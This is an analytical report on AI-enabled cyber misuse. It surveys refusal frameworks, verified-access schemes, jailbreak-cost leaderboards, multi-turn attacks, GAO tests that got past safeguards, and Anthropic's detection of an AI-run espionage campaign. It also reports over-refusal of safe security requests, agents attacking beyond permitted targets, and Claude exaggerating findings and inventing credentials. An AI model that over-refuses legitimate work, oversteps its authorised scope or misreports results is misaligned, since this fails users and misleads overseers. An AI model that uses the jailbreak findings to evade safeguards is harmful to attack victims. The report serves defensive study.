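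Attackers who give an agent little supervision can also cause damage they don't want. In at least one retail attack, the agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data, which has no obvious benefit for someone who steals card details from working shops. Yu and colleagues' experiment showed a milder form of the same problem, with 15 of the 20 testers with AI going beyond the targets they had permission to attack, compared with two of the 20 without it. A beginner with an agent may therefore be dangerous partly because they don't understand what it is doing.

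Gambit's evidence has gaps. The operator had deleted 57 of the 105 projects, and some of the claimed compromises are based on the AI's own logs. Gambit checked a substantial part of these against stolen files and malicious code on live websites and found them accurate, but says a few errors are possible.

### What the operators already knew

Some attackers leave behind logs of their requests to AI models, which give a more direct view of their abilities. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analysed such logs and found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined how much AI could help. Unskilled attackers produced malware that partly worked, but they could hardly improve or repair it. Skilled attackers built advanced attack platforms and found series of previously unknown software flaws.

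One of the weaker attackers got a basic tool from AI for knocking websites offline with floods of traffic. This person understood little about programming but apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions. Another ran a large bulk-email operation. Talos rated this person an intermediate to advanced email operator but a novice to intermediate programmer. AI built almost the entire system, but the check that verifies an email's origin failed throughout the period Talos studied, and Gmail began limiting the messages.

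An attacker can be skilled in one area and not in another. The email operator relied on AI for programming but had years of knowledge about how email providers treat bulk senders, and noticed when the AI's reports made no sense. Someone who knew neither programming nor bulk email might have accepted those reports. Talos could study only people careless enough to leave their logs behind, so its cases may not represent attackers in general.

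Several of the operators in Anthropic's September 2026 report had relevant training or experience. At least two members of GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, were studying at a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive cyber role at another. Anthropic linked the Russian-speaking espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, an established hacking group. AI may have greatly increased what these people could do, but their cases can't show that it enables beginners to carry out espionage.

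Anthropic also found that people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, even when AI carried out most of an operation. Their involvement matters for who bears responsibility, but it is weak evidence that attackers still need expertise. Choosing a retailer with many customers takes no technical training, and the firewall attackers appear to have targeted whatever their scans found. In the Mexican campaign, Claude identified the water utility's most important server without anyone asking it to look for one.

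It is unclear how skilled the Mexican operator was. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports Gambit's finding that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI automation, and VentureBeat reports that the operator gave Claude a detailed playbook. If the operator wrote the playbook, they probably knew a good deal about intrusions, but they could have copied it or had another model write it. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems, though many experienced intruders don't know much about them either. The case shows how much work AI can do for an attacker, but we can't tell from it how little an attacker needs to know.

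Much of this evidence about the value of human skill also comes from models weaker than the best available in December 2026. Testers working with Yu and colleagues' agent did better in the internal network than the agent alone, but the agent ran on a low-cost DeepSeek model. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human direction in the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy tests, although their safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. If a beginner had these models with their safeguards off, the ability to steer an agent would matter much less. Guardrails on the strongest models could then greatly limit what a beginner can do, even if they only slow down an expert.

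## Whether a model can tell an analyst or defender from an attacker

Strict guardrails on the strongest models could hold back inexperienced attackers, but they can also hold back defenders unless the developer can tell them apart. A conversation seldom proves that a user has permission, so developers need other ways to decide. They can judge a request by its topic, the likely effect of the answer or the setting in which an agent would act. They can also vet users before any request arrives.

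### Why topic, stated purpose and wording mislead

The topic of a request is easy to detect but reveals little about the user's intent. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) compares an explanation of ransomware with a working ransomware program. Both have the same topic, but only the program can lock a hospital's files. A filter based on topic has to block both or allow both.

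A stated purpose is more specific, but it comes from the user. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, one of them explicitly malicious. All three models refused that request and carried out the other. Stated malice is a good reason to refuse, but an attacker can leave it out.

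Stating a respectable purpose can also make one model help more and another help less. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) added plausible explanations that the models could not check, such as coursework or an authorised test for a client, to requests from a set of 50 security tasks. Three of the five models hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without an explanation and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, depending on the explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it helped with fewer of the safe ones.

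The wording of a request is also an unreliable guide to who is asking, because a small change can matter more than a long explanation. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests about making a program start automatically, one for Windows computers and one for a type of network equipment. MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour puts both under the same technique, but experts rated the Windows request as low risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the other as medium risk and quite uncommon.

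### Judging a request by its likely effect

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose ignoring the stated purpose and estimating what a complete answer would do. They had experts write harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rate them on a set of candidate properties. Whenever two similar requests seemed to deserve different treatment, the researchers redefined the properties to separate them better, and dropped any that could not. Five properties remained:

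- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack that the model would carry out.
- **Offensive risk** is the harm that could follow if the user had bad intentions.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise that the answer would supply.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest people make such a request.

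The first and third indicate how much the answer would improve an attacker's chances, and offensive risk measures how much harm an attack could do. The researchers assess harm one request at a time because a few capable attackers cause much of the total damage. They add up the benefit across all users because defensive value comes from many people getting ordinary help.

One example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them and erase the record of the activity. Experts judged that a model that complied would be doing a meaningful part of a theft. They rated the risk as medium, the skill required as fairly low and the defensive benefit as limited, and thought honest users would rarely ask for it. A developer could therefore have the model refuse the request without deciding whether the user was lying.

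The framework lets the developer set the threshold. Under the strictest policy Linder and colleagues describe, a model helps only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. More permissive policies use all five properties.

The method has two main weaknesses. Experts made the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, especially about how common a request is, so a developer would need to automate judgements that people find difficult. The framework also assesses each request separately, which an attacker can exploit by splitting the work across several requests. Linder and colleagues accept that developers therefore also need controls that analyse many requests together.

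#### Why Scale scores the request before the answer

Scale AI, which tests models for developers and other clients, uses a similar approach to find failures. Oathout and colleagues explain that graders first score what the user asked for without seeing the model's answer, then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm by considering what the user would still have to supply.

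The question is judged before the answer because the answer can make the question look more or less malicious than it was. Scoring them separately also helps identify what went wrong, such as a model giving attack code to someone who asked a defensive question, or refusing to answer that question.

Scale then combines the scores. The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give to fail. Providing the same working scanner is a medium-severity failure if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders ignore users' claims such as that they are penetration testers. They also score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool.

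Scale's rules are a sensible way to make graders consistent, but they can't determine who is asking. A hired penetration tester also has to name a target, which makes the request look worse under those rules.

### Judging the setting in which an agent acts

An agent can sometimes examine a system before deciding whether to attack it, which a chatbot without tools can't do. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, argue that agents should do this rather than rely on the user's description. They divide targets into three categories:

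| Category | Targets | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Government, healthcare, power grids and transport | Always refuse |
| Yellow | Everything that is neither red nor green | Decide from the context |
| Green | Practice systems and other clearly artificial targets | Always help |

Most security work falls in the yellow category, which gives the least guidance. The red category also has a drawback, since hospitals and power companies need people to test their defences too. Jones and colleagues intend the categories as a starting point and want policymakers, companies and security professionals to refine the boundaries.

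Jones and colleagues tested eight models on 20 realistic tasks involving red targets, running each model five times on each task. A model examined the target, recognised what it was and refused in only 18 of the 800 runs. Six of the eight models refused in 5% of their runs or fewer. GPT-5.2 refused in 62%, but only 13 of its refusals came after it had recognised the setting.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of these tasks, but it refused every task in an easier set, where the targets were harmless practice pages that the requests made look real. The models were evidently responding more to the request than to the target. All eight are older than the models now on sale, so the refusal rates are out of date. However often an agent refuses, though, it can still be misled by the request if it never looks at the target.

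Looking at the target still doesn't reveal whether its owner has agreed to a test. Suppose a hospital hires someone to attack its patient website. A topic filter might block both the tester and a student writing about hospital security. A developer who judged the likely effect would let the student through and might refuse the tester, depending on how much of the attack the model would perform. Under the red category, the agent would refuse the tester outright. Each method would treat the tester the same as an extortionist who sent the same request.

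### How well current models separate safe and risky requests

Saebo and colleagues used CyberDualEval, a set of 430 tasks, to test whether ten models help with harmful requests or refuse legitimate ones. Each task starts with software that has either a known type of flaw or a flaw built in deliberately. The model receives three separate requests: to find and explain a flaw, to demonstrate that the flaw is real, and to turn it into a working attack.

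Explanations always count as safe and working attacks as risky. Demonstrations range from one that only crashes a program to one that is almost a finished attack, so three security experts rated every demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning less work left for an attacker. In the main results, demonstrations rated 1 or 2 count as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

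The researchers tested this dividing line by giving two open-weight models working demonstrations and asking them to build attacks. With a level 4 demonstration, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one. At level 3, it succeeded on 17 of 24 tasks with a demonstration and 14 without.

Each model had one attempt at every request. The researchers calculated "refusal quality" by adding the share of safe requests a model helped with to the share of risky ones it refused, then subtracting 1. A perfect model would score 1, while a model that refused everything or nothing would score 0.

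| Model or rule | Safe requests helped with | Risky requests refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: explain flaws, refuse everything else | 73.3% | 100% | 0.733 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 0% | 0 |

None of the ten models did better than the simple rule, which does not depend on how dangerous a demonstration is. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused all 157 safe demonstrations. Each of the five refused between 28% and 62% of all safe requests.

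The other two closed models made finer distinctions, but poor ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused about 4% of the safe demonstrations and 13% of the risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe demonstrations (93%) than the risky ones (76%). The three open-weight models hardly ever refused and completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

Filters run by the companies, rather than the models themselves, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Some filters acted late. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working demonstration or attack in 12 of the cases that ended in refusal. GPT-6 Astra's filters stopped almost all refused requests immediately.

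Over-refusal may be less of a problem in practice than these figures suggest. Saebo and colleagues counted a request as refused if the service passed it to a weaker model, which might still have given useful help. The tasks are also much closer to the boundary than the average security question, so they don't show how often ordinary defenders are refused.

It is also unclear how well any filter could do on this test. When two experts rated the same demonstration, they chose the same level only about half the time, and in 18% of cases they disagreed about which side of the dividing line it belonged on. CyberDualEval also tests only whether a filter can recognise dangerous work, which is easier than recognising who is dangerous. Because the researchers judged requests by content, refusing to build an attack for an authorised penetration tester counts as correct.

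### When most users are honest

Oathout and colleagues write that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. Even a fairly accurate filter is therefore wrong most of the times it blocks a request.

Suppose a service receives a million security requests and 1% are malicious. Its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones.

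| | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Allowed | 1,000 | 940,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |

The filter blocks 58,500 requests, of which only 9,000, about 15%, are malicious. If just 0.1% of all requests were malicious, fewer than 2% of the blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct in the original example, the filter would have to cut its wrongful blocks from 5% of legitimate requests to about 0.9% while still catching as many attackers.

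A filter with these results may still be worth having. Stopping one serious intrusion could justify inconveniencing several programmers, particularly if they can rephrase the question or get an answer from an older model. But as Bianco stresses in the "safety penalty" argument, the inconvenience falls mostly on the people the filter is supposed to protect.

Checking users in advance could improve these figures. If 80% of the legitimate requests came from verified users who were exempt from the filter, it would wrongly block 9,900 requests instead of 49,500. Nearly half of its blocks would then be correct, even though the filter was no more accurate. This assumes no attacker gets verified.

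### Checking the person

In explaining Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful versions of high-risk work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Verified access mainly addresses who is doing the work.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company began in April by giving eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. OpenAI was less restrictive at the time. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

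Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, by which time the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a broader scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
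| Defense Access | Responding to breaches, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, and those seeking Red Team Access need further proof, such as a recognised accreditation or testers with professional certificates. In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance, though Anthropic still depends on the customer to keep that promise.

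Approval loosens the cybersecurity safeguards but doesn't remove them. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for work that their tier allows.

OpenAI's Daybreak scheme began in May and gained two tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as studying malware and responding to breaches. Daybreak Red is for organisations that do penetration testing or advanced research. OpenAI explains in its guide to the scheme that Blue alone doesn't reduce refusals on the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

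Red also gives access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, but the most recent, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few customers would get it at first because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. This training should help when an agent goes beyond its task, but it protects less against a user who sets an unlawful scope.

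#### Who is left out

Independent penetration testers can get only the lower tier of access from Anthropic or OpenAI through the normal application process, even if they do the same work as a large firm. Anthropic's scheme excludes free accounts, and OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Smaller testing firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access without a major accreditation, but they need at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. These conditions make it harder to invent a company to get access, but they also exclude honest newcomers.

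An applicant's location can also matter. Anthropic wrote in October that it considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a power company outside the United States may need approval from both before it can use that tier to test its own systems.

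The wait for approval is another limit, especially for a team that has just found an intruder. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access reviews. Cost can also exclude organisations, and in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* OpenAI invites critical infrastructure operators, non-profits and maintainers of open-source software to ask for subsidised access.

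#### How access could leak

A thief could steal a verified user's login details, an employee could misuse them, or a company could let its customers use the model without approval. The schemes' security rules are meant to prevent this. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, and limits API keys to seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling their access or passing it on.

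Both companies restrict work for customers. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before using its access on a customer's behalf. In the managed services Anthropic permits, the firm's own staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work, so a customer can't use the firm to avoid verification.

These measures do little about an approved person who turns malicious, so Anthropic usually requires data retention to monitor for misuse. The remaining safeguards may not stop everything the rules prohibit. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting Anthropic's approval within days and then finding that the continuing ban on ransomware seemed "more of a suggestion" than a firm control. This is one user's experience, apparently from before Anthropic introduced the three tiers.

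### Whether verified access covers intelligence analysts

Both schemes are designed for people who protect computer systems, not for intelligence analysts, and Anthropic's adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI includes "threat intelligence", the computer security term for studying attackers and their methods, among Daybreak's uses. An analyst who tracks hacking groups might therefore qualify, but one who studies foreign armies or political movements would have no obvious reason to apply.

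Working for a government does not by itself disqualify an applicant. OpenAI has a separate application route for governments, and Anthropic accepts government red teams, which test their own side's defences. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO joined Project Glasswing. But in October, Anthropic said it takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of a higher risk that they will pass on the capabilities or use them for something else. A company that mainly supplies tools to an intelligence agency could therefore find it harder to qualify than a bank.

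Analysts may seldom need such a verification scheme, because there is little reason for cybersecurity classifiers to block translation, summaries or the ranking of documents. One exception is research on people and systems using public sources. Anthropic considers this research low-risk, but Fable 5's classifiers often block requests for it as part of their safety margin. A journalist or business analyst whose request was blocked might not qualify for verification, because their work isn't computer security.

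Intelligence agencies can get models through government contracts instead, as the US military did with Claude in Maven. A contract identifies the customer more reliably than a photo ID does, but it may give the developer less opportunity to check how the customer uses the model. Anthropic monitors most of its verified security users for misuse, but Amodei said the company had no access to the military's use of Claude.

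## Whether guardrails hold against a persistent user

Providers can settle some questions through verified access before a conversation begins, but most users never apply for it. When a model refuses one of these users, they can try again, and even if each attempt has only a small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attempts.

If each attempt to get past a guardrail has a 1% chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts, a user who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

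### How bans change the odds

The table shows how that figure changes if each failed attempt carries a fixed chance of a ban and the user makes up to 100 attempts per account.

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Chance of success with one account | Chance of success with five accounts in turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 44% | 94% |
| 5% | 17% | 60% |
| 10% | 9% | 38% |

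A 5% chance of a ban cuts a single-account user's chance of success from 63% to 17%, but a user who can open four more accounts regains nearly all of the lost chance. Anthropic has found influence operators who switched between accounts and used foreign phone numbers, and criminal resellers who replaced stolen API keys as they ran out.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and resending the same words usually gets the same refusal. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent four models 72 harmful cyber requests ten times each, without jailbreaks. If every try had an independent 1% chance of success, about seven of the 72 requests would have got a useful answer at least once. The actual number was zero for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one for GPT-5.6 Sol and three for Grok 4.5. Persistence helps mainly when the user changes something between attempts,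 and a user who learns from each refusal can improve their chances.

### What a reusable jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI safeguards. Its leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get detailed, relevant answers to at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cyber requests covered subjects such as network intrusion, malware and data theft.

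The researchers assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They first tested each candidate on eight requests per field. They tested those that did well on 24 more, and those that did well again on the full set of 72.

The table gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak.

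| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

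"Over $14,200" means that none of the candidates worked. The researchers are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak with their tools, if one exists, would cost at least that much. The true cost could be far higher, but $14,200 alone would not deter a serious criminal. The operator of the retail campaign probably spent a similar amount on AI in seven weeks.

FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a much lower figure of $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards. That appears to be the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $206 estimate is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, because it includes the cost of checking that the jailbreak is reliable and accounts for many of the successful jailbreaks being variations on the same idea.

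#### Expertise and the number of attempts

Against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, skill in choosing combinations mattered much more than the number tried. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 (about 6%) were universal against Grok in at least one field, and 18 (about 2%) were against Gemini. Of the 500 that the experienced tester chose, 385 (77%) worked against Grok and 231 (about 46%) against Gemini.

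Neither approach produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That is strong evidence that both models resist common techniques, but the toolkit can generate more than 100 million combinations. Finding no jailbreaks in a random sample of 1,000 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean hundreds of thousands of working combinations.

The costs include only the price of using the models, not the effect of bans. At Gemini's rate of 18 in 1,000, a random search would take about 56 combinations on average to find one that worked. Testing each on eight requests would require more than 400 harmful requests. If each request carried even a 1% chance of a ban, an account would avoid a ban only about 1% of the time. Good account monitoring could therefore make a cheap jailbreak much harder to find, though an attacker who copied a working one from someone else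 would not need to search.

#### Why the companies differ

Part of the difference in cyber seems to come from checks that run before the model answers. When the researchers sent cyber requests without a jailbreak, these checks blocked every request to Anthropic's Fable 5. They blocked 81% of the more technical requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 94% of the more openly malicious ones. Google's and SpaceXAI's services blocked no requests before the model answered, so any refusal had to come from the model.

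Biology shows a similar pattern. Google and SpaceXAI blocked most plain biology requests before their models answered, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either company's model in that field. But early blocking can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's service blocked few requests about chemical weapons or explosives before GPT-5.6 Sol answered, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for that model in those fields either.

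Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Earlier models from both companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every candidate jailbreak. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 fixed the biology weaknesses of Grok 4.3 but had at least as many universal jailbreaks in every other field.

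The gap may have narrowed since July. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking by the security vendor F5, places the newer Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. F5 uses a different test, so its scores can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's prices.

#### The proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards. It requires that no publicly known or easily found version of the tested jailbreaks can reliably get a model to give practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use and have described publicly. The researchers recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers separately, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They also want developers to test techniques both singly and in combination.

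Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against attacks that their competitors could already stop, so their developers could have done better with existing methods. A model that passes may still have weaknesses that the test doesn't cover. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, but this would give developers a reason to fit their defences to the known attacks. FAR.AI holds some attacks back and revises the test, which should reduce that problem.

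The standard also leaves out the most persistent attackers. Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI, acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the tests excluded attacks that adapt after each refusal. Timm and colleagues deferred these attacks because searching against a live model is expensive, though they consider them particularly effective against the best-defended models.

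The researchers also did not let the models act as agents or check whether the answers were accurate. A jailbreak can make a model less capable, as Anthropic found in some of its tests, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this loss disappears as models improve. They also chose plainly harmful requests, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would respond to someone who asks it to translate and rank stolen files.

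### Attackers who adapt

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single attempts with attacks that continue over several turns of a conversation. Single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about 2% of the time, and longer attacks about 11%. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from about 3% to 25%. For Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1, it rose by over 54 percentage points.

Longer attacks weren't always more successful. Three Amazon models resisted them better than single attempts. Turning on Grok 4.1's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, was associated with a fall of about 45 points in the success of longer attacks. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, but it found that longer attacks worked better on some models and worse on others. Its results suggest that a score based on single attempts is a poor guide to how well a model will resist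 a persistent user.

Another way to measure resistance is how long a model takes to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that testers had eventually broken every system they tried, but that for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies credited engineering work for the improvement and found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks.

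A successful jailbreak can also be hard to repair. CyberScoop reports that one found during government testing was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of trying to patch the flaw. The company could do this before an attacker found the same weakness, which is the main benefit of giving outside testers close access.

#### The Government Accountability Office's tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, four of the most used AI platforms (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). Investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

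All four platforms produced usable plans in less than 12 hours. Each first responded with some form of safeguard, such as refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's investigators got past these safeguards using common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

GAO says that the information was not new but that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Intelligence analysts get the same kind of help from models. The plans are therefore clearer evidence that the platforms save time than that they give access to secret knowledge.

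According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so the results don't support a ranking of the companies or a reliable success rate. But four successes out of four would be unlikely if such attempts rarely worked. A team with a 50% chance on each platform would succeed on all four only about 6% of the time.

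The tests concerned physical attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about cyber misuse. Companies protect some subjects better than others, as Grok's results in biology and cyber show. The tasks also differ, because a written plan is useful as soon as the user has it, while an intruder may need working code and further help each time something goes wrong, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

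Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's test, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models passed FAR.AI's. Timing is probably one reason for the difference. GAO ran its tests in April, before Anthropic released Fable 5, and all four companies told the agency that they had since improved their safeguards. GAO's investigators could also respond to each refusal, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks. No one can say how much of the difference comes from better guardrails without repeating GAO's tests on newer models.

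### Catching an attacker who has got through

If a persistent attacker gets past the refusals and classifiers, the developer can still detect the operation and end it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company did this to a group it calls GTG-1002, whose operators had posed as defensive testers. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

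Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says that the attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered detection, though their false story had worked for long enough to get the campaign under way. At the campaign's peak, their system sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, faster than any person could type. A slower operation against one or two targets would have been less conspicuous.

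Anthropic's report does not give the campaign's start date, so it doesn't establish how long detection took. Its examples do show how quickly a developer would have to act. In one, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and use it to enter a system. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents by intelligence value. People spent only minutes approving each stage. Together, the two jobs take three to ten hours, so a developer that noticed an intrusion the next day could be too late to prevent the theft.

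After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its full extent, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect automated attacks earlier. Bans could stop the group from using Claude on those accounts, but could not remove the group from a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had already handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

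The response probably limited the damage, because an undetected operation could have continued against the remaining targets. It also gave victims information they might not otherwise have had, but it came too late to prevent the breaches they had already suffered. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) made a similar point when it asked Anthropic to testify, writing that the case showed what a well-resourced state group could do with a commercial model even when the provider had strong safeguards and responded quickly.

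Some specialists doubted Anthropic's account. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reports that many people in the security industry thought the AI's role was unclear. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

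Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its work. These doubts matter more for judging how much Claude helped than for judging the guardrails, because even if Claude's role was modest, the group got it to work on real intrusions before Anthropic stopped them.

### The record of the strongest models

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. This is encouraging, especially alongside FAR.AI's result for Fable 5. The two findings complement each other because FAR.AI tested whether known techniques could defeat the guardrails, while Anthropic looked for people who had done so.

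The Mythos part of the record is weaker evidence about refusals and classifiers. California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it feared that criminals would use the model to find software flaws. An absence of criminal activity may therefore mainly reflect restricted access. Fable 5 is a better test of guardrails on a public service, but it was available for only about two months of the period.

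At least some criminals wanted Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. These attempts make it less plausible that attackers stayed away from the strongest models simply because older ones met their needs, although the evidence comes from one group and may not apply to others.

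The harder problem is that the company can report only the operations it detects. If it detects half of all malicious operations on a model, it would miss five out of five only about 3% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that there had been very few. If it detects only one in ten, it would miss ten out of ten about 35% of the time, so finding none would be very weak evidence.

Anthropic has not published a detection rate, but its other cases show that misuse can continue for weeks. The activist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and mixed the malicious requests with the owners' traffic. An attacker who began doing the same with Fable 5 in early August might not have been discovered until after the period the report covers.

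Anthropic did find one case of misuse involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. It was illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model without permission. The case shows that the company's monitoring can catch some prohibited activity, but not how well it would catch an intrusion, which might involve far fewer requests and look like ordinary security work.

Undetected cyber misuse of Fable 5 would mean that someone had got past both the safeguards on individual requests and the monitoring meant to catch misuse that those safeguards miss. Fable 5 could also give an attacker more help than most models could. If a developer wrongly believed that no misuse had occurred, it might make matters worse by loosening restrictions that attackers were already evading.

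People outside Anthropic can partly check the claim, because attackers sometimes leave records exposed, as in the Mexican breach. Similar records of Fable 5 helping with a real intrusion during those months would show that Anthropic had missed something. If investigators keep finding exposed records and none shows Fable being used, the claim will become more convincing.

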